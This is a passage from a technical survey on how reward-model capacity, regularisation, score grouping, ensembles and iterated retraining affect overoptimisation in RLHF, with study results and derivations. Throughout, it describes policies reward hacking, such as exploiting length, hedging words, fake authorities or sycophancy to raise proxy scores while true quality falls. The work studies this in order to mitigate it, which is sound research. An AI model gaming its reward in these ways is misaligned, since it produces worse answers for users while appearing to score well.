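To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. One proxy kept the true reward's rankings but shrank the differences between its scores. Although this proxy was perfectly accurate, training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on several learned reward models with accuracies of about 60% to 75%. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had less variance. This advantage faded with longer training because the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

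Across the seven rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on standard pairs. Two of the seven were perfectly accurate by construction, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. Among the five learned reward models, variance rose together with accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. Accuracy on standard pairs can also be misleading. The reward model that had never trained on the policy's responses ranked 76.2% of the standard pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy had written.

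### Mistakes that matter and mistakes that don't

A small reward model makes more mistakes, but some of them may be harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed which errors affect a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Misjudging a response that scores below the policy's average usually does little damage, because training makes that response less likely anyway. Overrating a bad response can cause reward hacking, and even when it doesn't, it can slow learning.

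Underrating a mediocre response can even help. Suppose a mediocre answer is worth 0.6, an excellent one is worth 1, and all others are worth 0. If the policy gives the mediocre answer 50% of the time and the excellent one 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.31. By the rule above, the push on the mediocre answer is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145, while the push on the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007. Training therefore moves the policy towards the mediocre answer and can keep it nearby for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training makes only the excellent answer more likely.

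Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that count only harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. The proofs assume a simplified policy and a single prompt.

### Benchmark scores in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well its chosen responses did. A small reward model that loses ten points on this benchmark is therefore likely to pick noticeably worse responses.

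Researchers used 17 reward models to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The lowest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, while those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced policies of roughly equal quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different model line than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than simply download the highest-scoring reward model.

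That plateau offers only limited reassurance about small reward models, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still count as a success. The result shows that a moderately accurate reward model can produce a good policy at some point in training, but leaves open whether the policy would stay good.

Older benchmarks are even less informative about high-scoring reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of leading reward models and the quality of the policies trained with them. *Nemotron-Cascade* suggests that scores above 90 are nearly saturated, and that at that level a reward model's particular weaknesses matter more than another point of accuracy.

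### Few parameters and close scores

One way low capacity can push scores together is by making the reward model's quality estimates less reliable. A well-calibrated model then gives responses similar scores, as in the earlier length example. A developer can partly correct this by rescaling the scores.

Accuracy loss is worse when the reward model can't distinguish two responses by quality. If the grader in Go and colleagues' 14-weight model gives two good answers the same ratings on all 13 qualities, only length separates them. As a policy improves, more of its answers will earn top ratings, and a growing share of the training signal will come from the inputs that still vary.

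Small networks in which every layer is trained have a different problem. The low "ties" score of the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model means that it often ranks a wrong answer above a right one, or spreads equally good answers as far apart as right and wrong ones. Its scores may vary widely, but much of the variation is arbitrary. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, a two-billion-parameter reward model had the highest reward variance of four public models for every starting policy. The policies gained the most proxy reward from it but, because it was inaccurate, not the most true reward.

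A reward model's total size doesn't determine how well its scores separate good responses from bad. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which uses reward scores to decide which answers to accept, found that a three-billion-parameter scorer did about as well as two with eight billion, in roughly half the running time. The paper attributes this to how cleanly the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer can measure that separation on the policy's own responses before training begins. This will show whether the reward model is too coarse to train the policy, but it won't reveal exploits the policy hasn't found yet.

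## Can a large reward model be restricted instead of shrunk?

Developers can keep a large pretrained reward model and still limit how far the preference data shape its scores. They can freeze most of the network, compress the representation that reaches the head, penalise badly scaled scores, delete some directions from the representation, or treat similar scores as ties. Several of these methods have produced better policies in reinforcement learning. Of these methods, only freezing greatly reduces the number of fitted parameters, and there is little evidence that it helps when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

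### Training only the head

The most literal way to restrict a large reward model is to train only the few thousand weights in its head. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* comes close to comparing this with retraining every layer. For each of two tasks, dialogue and summarising Reddit posts, the researchers used an already trained reward model to train policies in several ways.

The table shows win rates after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The dialogue figures include a correction for length.

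| Reward model | Dialogue, 3-billion policy | Dialogue, 8-billion policy | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| All layers retrained beforehand | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Head updated during policy training | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Head and an added module updated during policy training | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating only the head worked about as well as retraining everything. It did slightly better on dialogue, but slightly worse without the length correction. On summaries, both did much worse than leaving the reward model unchanged.

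The two versions learned from different labels, which confounds the comparison. Full retraining used the preference labels in an existing dataset. The head learned from labels based on the reward model's own scores, which contain no new information about what people want. In each group of responses, the highest-scoring one was labelled as better than the lowest-scoring one.

The last row is the paper's proposed method. It adds a module that reads the policy's internal representation of each response, so the reward model can adjust as the policy changes. For the larger dialogue policy, this module has about 34 million weights, roughly 8,000 times as many as the head. The best results therefore came from fitting more parameters than the head has and giving the reward model an extra input, while the language model underneath stayed frozen.

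Low-rank updates restrict a reward model more than full fine-tuning but less than training only its head. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which an ensemble of reward models with separate low-rank updates resisted reward hacking better than one whose members differed only in their linear heads. However, low-rank training does not always prevent overfitting. Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models this way, and the models still memorised many training comparisons.

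### Charging for information

Instead of fixing the representation, a developer can let the whole network train but make it costly to pass information to the head. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, did this with an information bottleneck. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y).

X is the text, S is a compressed representation of it, and Y records which response people preferred. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

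The first term measures how well the compressed representation S predicts people's choices. The second measures how much information S contains about the text beyond what the choice already provides. For example, the second term is large if S records the exact wording of an answer. β sets how heavily that extra information is penalized, and is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.

Neither quantity can be calculated directly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. For each number in S, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, then draws a random value from that normal distribution. A small network converts the drawn values into a reward. For a pair in which people preferred A to B, training maximises

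log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − β × (cost of A + cost of B).

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The cost of a response is the KL divergence between its distribution over S and a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number in S adds

½ × (μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²).

A number with μ = 0 and τ = 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise, unrelated to the response. With μ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the number is informative and the penalty is 3.8 nats. Training therefore favors transmitting a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

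This should discourage the network from memorising incidental details of individual answers. The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help to predict the labels, but a widespread shortcut such as length does help, so whether it is removed depends on what else the network can detect. In the earlier example, where the longer answer wins 65% of pairs, knowing only which answer is longer reduces the average loss by 0.046 nats. A quality estimate that is right 80% of the time reduces it by 0.193, while one that is right 60% of the time reduces it by only 0.020. Suppose transmitting length incurs the same penalty as transmitting quality, and the penalty is large enough that only one is worth keeping. The network would then keep quality if the estimate is right 80% of the time, and length if it is right 60% of the time.

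Miao and colleagues tested the method using Gao and colleagues' experimental design, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the largest ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With the bottleneck, both rose throughout training. Reversing 25% of the preference labels made the ordinary reward model noticeably less stable but had little effect on the bottlenecked one. Final gold reward also increased with the size of the bottlenecked model, so the benefit didn't depend on keeping the reward model small.

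A KL penalty alone was a poor substitute. Small penalties reduced overoptimisation with the ordinary reward model, but those above 0.001 also substantially reduced gold reward.

They then trained seven-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies' answers to requests for help. The policy trained with the bottleneck won 54.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, a fairer comparison, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

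The compressed representation can also help detect overoptimisation. In this representation, responses that GPT-4 judged overoptimised tended to lie far from the starting policy's responses. Miao and colleagues cluster the new policy's responses and add up the distances from each cluster's centre to the nearest starting-policy response, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, this total jumped between steps 600 and 700. A developer could use such a jump to decide when to stop training, even if a different reward model supplies the rewards.

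### Controlling the scale of the scores

A linear head's score can be written as

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where w is the head's list of weights, h is the representation of the response, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ψ is the angle between the two. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that ‖w‖ stays close to 1 during training. To widen the gap between two scores, training must therefore change the representations. It pushes the preferred and rejected responses further apart, and the lengths of the representations become more varied. Hong and colleagues argue that this variation is a major cause of errors on unfamiliar responses.

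Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ × (average score in the batch)².

A batch is the set of pairs that training processes together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. Hong and colleagues say the penalty acts on outliers, but its derivative is the same for every response in the batch and is proportional to the batch's average score, so it discourages extreme scores only when they shift that average. For example, a batch with scores of 100 and −100 incurs no penalty.

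In their experiments it nevertheless made the representations' lengths less varied, and it improved agreement with a gold reward model on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models. A stricter alternative, which divided out the size of the scores altogether, did worse than ordinary training in every test, so the size of a score evidently carries some useful information.

Hong and colleagues used three-billion-parameter reward models, with and without the penalty, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five passes through the prompts. The gold reward rose throughout training with the penalty but levelled off in the second half without it. In a second experiment, with eight-billion-parameter reward models, the results differed mainly in length: answers averaged 1,337 tokens with the penalty and 2,180 without it. The length-corrected win rate was only slightly higher with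 the penalty, at 9.0% against 8.4%.

Accuracy on RM-Bench helps explain the shorter answers. With the strongest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs, where style is misleading, but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy ones, where style favours the better response. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 70.0% against 70.1%, so the average alone would have hidden these shifts. The reward model seems to rely less on style without being better at judging quality.

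The penalty didn't make the representation simpler. Hong and colleagues measured its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the responses' representations vary. The rank was 23 for the ordinary reward model and 33 for the penalised one on the training data, but about 34 for both on new data. The ordinary model had compressed its training examples into fewer directions than it used for new data, so its lower rank was a sign of overfitting.

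### Deleting the directions that exploits use

The methods so far restrict the reward model without using information about how a policy will exploit it. If researchers have examples of an exploit, they can look for the direction in the representation associated with it and make the head ignore that direction. This is a practical version of the earlier idealised case, in which removing the right directions left only the true reward.

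*HARVE* provides a method of this kind and a benchmark for testing it. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a "hacked" one that contains one of 13 kinds of flaw. Of these pairs, 784 cover law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound responses for them, and a language model then created the hacked responses by adding a flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure almost the same. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of general instructions.

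On the 967 pairs reserved for testing, eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters gave the sound response the higher score 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. The smallest model scored lowest. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, below a three-billion-parameter model (82.8%) and an eight-billion-parameter model (84.1%) from a different family with different training. It scored about ten points higher than the 1.8-billion-parameter model in its own family, so size still seems to help when the training is similar.

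Average scores also hide severe weaknesses. A three-billion-parameter model scored 74% overall but rated the sound response higher only 21% of the time when the hacked one was missing necessary caveats.

To repair a reward model, the researchers pick the three or four professional categories in which it does worst. For each category, they take the training pairs that fooled it and average the difference between the hacked and sound responses' representations. If P is the projection onto the directions they find, the new head is

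w_new = w − α × P w.

The edit multiplies the head's weight along those directions by 1 − α, so α = 1 removes it. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, which reverse the weight's sign. With α = 2.5, it becomes −1.5 times its original value. The edited head therefore penalises the features that the original head rewarded.

Accuracy on the targeted categories rose by an average of 21.1 points, compared with about 7 for the better of two attempts at fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other categories fell by up to 1.9 points for three of the eight models and rose for the rest. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose for seven models, but the researchers also considered RM-Bench performance when choosing α, so that result is not fully independent. They also left out the easy pairs, where Hong and colleagues' penalty had lowered accuracy. Nobody has yet trained a policy against the edited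 reward models.

The "mechanistic reward shaping" in *One Bias After Another* works in almost the same way, but each direction represents a general bias instead of an exploit. To find the length direction, the researchers compare the representations of concise and wordy versions of correct answers. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then replace each representation h with

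h − (p · h) p.

With a linear head, this gives exactly the same scores as removing p from the head's weights, which is the *HARVE* edit with one direction and α = 1.

Removing the length direction reduced the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for an older reward model with a strong preference for length. Average accuracy across five reward models fell by less than a point. When the models were used to select the best of 64 responses, removing the direction improved the length-corrected win rate for four of the five and raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are modest, and the study didn't include reinforcement learning.

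Removing a direction can also remove useful information. The researchers removed the directions associated with stated confidence, hoping the reward models would then favour confident wording mainly when the answer was right. The correlation between the preferred level of confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one eight-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another of the same size. Removing only half of each component left the second model's correlation unchanged.

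Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers couldn't reduce a reward model's preference for agreeing with a user's wrong answer without trade-offs, such as reducing its preference for agreeing with a right one. Agreement with the user overlaps with signals that the reward model needs in its representation. The researchers also considered a preference for the writing styles of particular language models too entangled to remove this way. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models.

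Better directions might help with some of these cases. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's representation using a few active features out of many possible ones, and these features are often easier to interpret. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier work that removed such features while fine-tuning a language model, to steer it away from misaligned behaviour. But that experiment didn't involve a reward model, and cleaner features wouldn't help if a bias and a real quality share the same feature.

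### Treating similar scores as ties

Restricting the reward model's output doesn't require knowing its internal directions. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models are "oversensitive", meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. When scoring answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't win one.

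Accuracy tests usually miss this problem because they contain few ties. Suppose responses come in distinct levels of quality, and the reward model's errors are always smaller than half the step between levels. The model then ranks every better response above every worse one and gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. But it almost never gives two equally good responses the same score. If some irrelevant feature explains the difference, the policy can learn to produce that feature. A threshold halfway between two levels would remove the difference without changing any correct ranking.

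In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are too close to separate:

1. They score each response several times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time. The spread of the scores is a rough measure of uncertainty.
2. For every two responses to a prompt, they estimate the probability that the scores differ by less than a margin Δ.
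3. They group responses so that this probability is high for every pair in a group.
4. They rank the groups and use the rank as the reward.

They chose the settings using 13 handwritten prompts. For the reward model in the Wimbledon example, Δ was 10 points.

To test the method on a known flaw, the researchers trained reward models mainly on whether responses followed instructions, but made 10% or 20% of the training pairs favour hedging words such as "possibly". With 20% of such pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. Limiting extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% of such pairs but failed badly with 20%.

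They also trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with four public reward models and two strengths of KL penalty. Across three benchmarks, this gave 24 comparisons between grouped and raw scores, with three runs for each setting. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons and worse by that much in none. This threshold can miss large failures. In one comparison on MATH, average accuracy fell from 51.6% with raw scores to 33.4% with grouping because one run went wrong, but the runs varied so much that the drop was within one standard deviation.

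Grouping the scores sometimes only reduced the loss in accuracy. With one reward model and the weaker KL penalty, the policy's accuracy on MATH fell from 47.2% to 39.5% after training on raw scores and to 45.9% after training on grouped scores.

Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns faster when its reward varies more. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this variation helps when it separates good responses from bad ones but hurts when it separates equally good ones. Their method groups scores to remove the harmful variation, but it also removes some of the useful variation. For one reward model, grouping raised the share of equally good pairs treated as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs ranked correctly from 97% to 83%. If all the responses to a prompt fall into one group, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt.

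*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* does the reverse by training the reward model to spread out the scores within each group of responses. Removing this part of the training lowered the length-corrected win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%. Spreading scores helps when small differences reflect real quality, but grouping them is safer when the differences mostly reflect a bias. Neither prevents a policy from exploiting a bias large enough to move a response from one score group to the next.

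### Adding capacity instead

An ensemble takes the opposite approach and increases the total number of parameters. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same data, with different random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R₅:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, so that a response does well only if every copy approves of it;
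- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises responses that the copies disagree about.

The researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, then selected the best of n responses, with n up to 12,500. At high n, the gold reward fell when they scored responses with a single 44-million-parameter reward model or with the mean of five. It didn't fall with the other two ways of combining scores, and the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models.

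In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles helped at every reward-model size tested, up to 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit adds to that of a larger model.

An ensemble can't remove errors that its members share. If each member's error has variance v and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

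v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

for k members. With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6v, and fifty reduce it only to 0.51v. Taking the lowest score doesn't solve the problem either, because if all the members reward padding, so does the lowest of their scores.

Ensemble members that train on the same pairs will share some errors, including those that come from which pairs happened to be in the dataset. Using different seeds does little to reduce this kind of error, which is the kind the d/N rule describes. For a regularised linear head on a frozen network, seeds make no difference because regularised logistic regression has a single best solution. An ensemble of such heads would need different training data or different frozen networks.

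Five reward models also take about five times as long to score a response. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several trained reward models into one. Fu and Xue extend this approach by copying parts of a language model to create eight "experts" in each layer they modify, one that is always active and seven that a router chooses between. They train this larger network on preference data, then average the experts to get a reward model of the original size.

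With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the gold reward under an ordinary reward model rose early in reinforcement learning and then collapsed. Under the merged model, it rose higher and then declined, but still ended well above where it did under the ordinary model. With four or six routed experts active during training, the merged model generally led to a higher gold reward than either weight averaging or an ensemble of four. It scored responses as fast as the ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

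However, the ordinary reward model used as the baseline in these experiments was weak. On one set of human preferences, its accuracy was 44.6%, worse than guessing. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their biases and fail to reveal them.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What it restricts or adds | Result under optimisation | Main weakness |
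|---|---|---|---|
| Training only the head | Fits a few thousand weights on a frozen network | Policies about as good as with full retraining | The comparison used different labels |
| Information bottleneck | Limits the information about the text that reaches the reward | Gold reward kept rising in reinforcement learning | Can keep a shortcut that predicts choices |
| Penalty on the batch's average score | Limits drift in the level of scores | Gold reward kept rising, and answers were much shorter | Lower accuracy on easy pairs |
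| Editing the head | Reverses the weight on three or four directions linked to known exploits | No test yet | Needs examples of each exploit |
| Removing bias directions | Removes the directions linked to a known bias | Small gains in best-of-64, no reinforcement learning | Fails on sycophancy |
| Grouping similar scores | Ignores small differences between scores | Better in 10 of 24 comparisons | Large biases remain, and some real differences disappear |
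| Ensemble with cautious scoring | Adds several reward models | No fall in best-of-n, a smaller fall in reinforcement learning | Shared errors and higher cost |
| Weight averaging | Averages several reward models into one | Lower gold reward than merged experts in one study | Shared errors |
| Merged experts | Adds experts during training, then averages them | Higher gold reward, with some decline after the peak | Weak baseline |

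The studies used different policies, gold standards and amounts of optimisation, so the methods can't be ranked from the table. Miao and colleagues compare restriction with added capacity directly, again with GPT-4 as judge. On requests for help, the policy trained with the information bottleneck won 43.1% of comparisons against one trained with an ensemble and lost 23.8%. Against one trained with weight averaging, it won 41.1% and lost 25.5%. On a different set of prompts, it was almost even with the weight-averaging policy, winning 30.3% and losing 29.2%.

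Developers can combine the bottleneck with an ensemble. When Miao and colleagues built an ensemble from reward models with the bottleneck, the resulting policy won 48.7% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary ensemble and lost 15.6%. One possible reason is that the bottleneck removes some errors that every member of an ordinary ensemble would share, which averaging can't remove.

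## How should capacity be matched to the preference data and the optimisation pressure?

More preference data can support more fitted parameters, and a more accurate reward model can usually withstand more optimisation. But no published formula gives the number of parameters to fit for a given number of comparisons. Recent theory sets an upper bound on how much any reward model can gain from a given dataset, but a developer still has to measure how close a reward model of a particular capacity comes to that bound.

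### A ceiling set by the comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed K. Their model is deliberately simple:

- There is a fixed collection of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ.
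- Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the policy must choose a suitable one.
- Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards or the prompt.
- The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average reward is that of an ordinary response.

The gain over the starting policy is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

or roughly σ√(2 × min{K, log(pM)}). The proof bounds the gain twice, once through K and once through M.

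The bound from K uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t times a response's reward above the average, where t is any positive number. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

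The bound from M comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a developer who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

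Neither argument depends on any property of the reward model. The ceiling is the same for a reward model with 14 fitted weights as for one with 14 billion, so no choice of capacity can exceed it in this setup, though a bad choice can fall far short of it.

With 20,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the data would limit the gain to 4.1σ. Best-of-256 uses 4.5 nats, which limits the gain to 3.0σ, so the optimisation budget is the tighter constraint. The two limits meet at 8.3 nats, or about 11,000 samples. More optimisation than that can't raise the limit above 4.1σ.

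Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the ceiling. With 20,000 comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among 200 responses, which reveals their full ranking. About 20 of them will suit any given prompt, and the best of 20 is 1.9σ above average. For very large datasets, this design comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, even when annotators make Bradley–Terry errors.

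The proof's ideal reward model scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a model, the policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so optimising too far brings no benefit but does no harm. Ordinary fitted networks lack this property because they can give high scores to responses unlike any in their training data. Capacity matters in practice because it affects these errors, which the ceiling doesn't account for.

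### Testing the law

To test the predicted dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and fully fine-tuned proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

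They then fitted this peak with a constant plus a multiple of a function of M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from the predicted form, √log M. When the labels had no noise, √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. With random errors in about a third of the labels, √log M still fitted well, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

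The practical conclusion is much the same with either function because both grow very slowly. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The curve had a similar shape at all three proxy sizes, but the fitted constants differed by size, so a larger proxy could still reach a higher peak from the same data.

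There are several reasons not to read the formula too literally:

- Rewards in the model are independent, so learning about one response reveals nothing about another. A real reward model is useful precisely because it generalises. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so the theory, taken at its word, would predict almost no gain. Its "responses" have to stand for something broader, such as kinds of response.
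- Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula makes data the tighter limit only if p is below about 0.005, and nobody has measured p.
- The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment can't separate the number of comparisons from their variety.
- Gold rewards weren't exactly normal. In four prompts that the researchers examined, the distributions all leaned towards low scores.
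- No policy was trained. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, which can't reveal exploits that emerge only during reinforcement learning.

The count M is also a crude measure of the preference data. In the Skywork experiments, Liu and colleagues combined almost all the popular public preference datasets, and this combination still performed worse than their own curated mixture.

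### How much optimisation can a given reward model take?

A result from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, starts from the reward model's error instead of the number of comparisons. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of its scores on the starting policy's responses. Let C measure how rare good responses are under that policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

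C/n + ε√n.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good response, which shrinks the C/n term, but also that they include a badly overrated one, which increases the ε√n term. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε justifies about 1.6 times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss grows as ε√n, so too large an n can do serious harm.

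One can combine this with the earlier d/N rule, although no published work tests the combination. If estimation error dominates, ε² is proportional to d/M, where d is the number of fitted coefficients and M is the number of comparisons. The best n is then proportional to (M/d)^(1/3), so it would double with an eighth as many coefficients or eight times as many comparisons. Once approximation error dominates, neither change helps much, and a reward model with more coefficients may be better.

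The two theories differ on how fast optimisation should grow with data. With ten times as many comparisons, Aouad and colleagues' bounds suggest between three and ten times as many samples, while the combined rule suggests only about twice as many. This is partly because Huang and colleagues guard against the worst arrangement of errors, whereas Aouad and colleagues describe the best possible use of the data. A developer can't safely calculate n from either theory.

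Huang and colleagues also propose a selection method that doesn't require finding the best n. It accepts a response with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, but the developer still has to choose how cautious it should be. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes another approach, which uses the shape of the upper tail of the rewards to decide how cautiously to select.

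### New comparisons and repeated passes

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data as well as the size of the proxy. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger ones didn't start learning sooner. The researchers warn that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

To check whether the small datasets simply gave the proxies too few training steps, they trained proxies on either one pass through 8,000 comparisons or four passes through 2,000, which take the same number of steps.

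| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The repeated passes did not improve the gold score at all, while the new comparisons improved it substantially.

Extra passes over the data can also reduce accuracy, as happened to Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models after the first pass. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains for a single pass to avoid this, because its datasets are small relative to the model's capacity. The number of passes is thus a separate capacity setting that is easy to adjust.

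The figure of 2,000 isn't a universal minimum, since the scores from Go and colleagues' 14-weight models settled after about 500 comparisons. A model with few weights and informative inputs needs less data to settle.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

More comparisons of the same kind don't necessarily correct the reward model where a policy exploits it. Developers therefore often train a policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new responses, retrain the reward model and repeat.

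Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Recall that d is the square root of the KL divergence, and that a single round earns a gold reward of d(α − β log d). Splitting the same distance into k rounds gives each round d/k. If every round has the same α and β and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

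The gain from splitting is βd log k. β is the only fitted coefficient in this expression, so on Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the coefficients, retraining reduces failures on unfamiliar responses but not regressional error.

Taken literally, the formula implies that k rounds, each run to its own peak, give k times the peak reward of one round, with no limit as k grows. This is far too optimistic. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k and did not test it there.

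Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model seven billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Over the four rounds, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed and gold reward rose, but most methods improved little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

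Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Part of the benefit came from having more data, since the last reward model had four times as much as the first. But training on only the newest comparisons, with the amount of data held constant, also gave much better results than a single round. At divergences above about 200 nats, gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Fresh comparisons evidently helped by covering the responses that the policy had learned to write.

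Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had overoptimised. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes this less reliable approach, but it also assumes shorter rounds, which might have ended before the policy overoptimised.

The larger reward model gave consistently better results than the smaller one, even when the researchers collected fresh data. The extra size helped most when they combined the reward models from different rounds into an ensemble.

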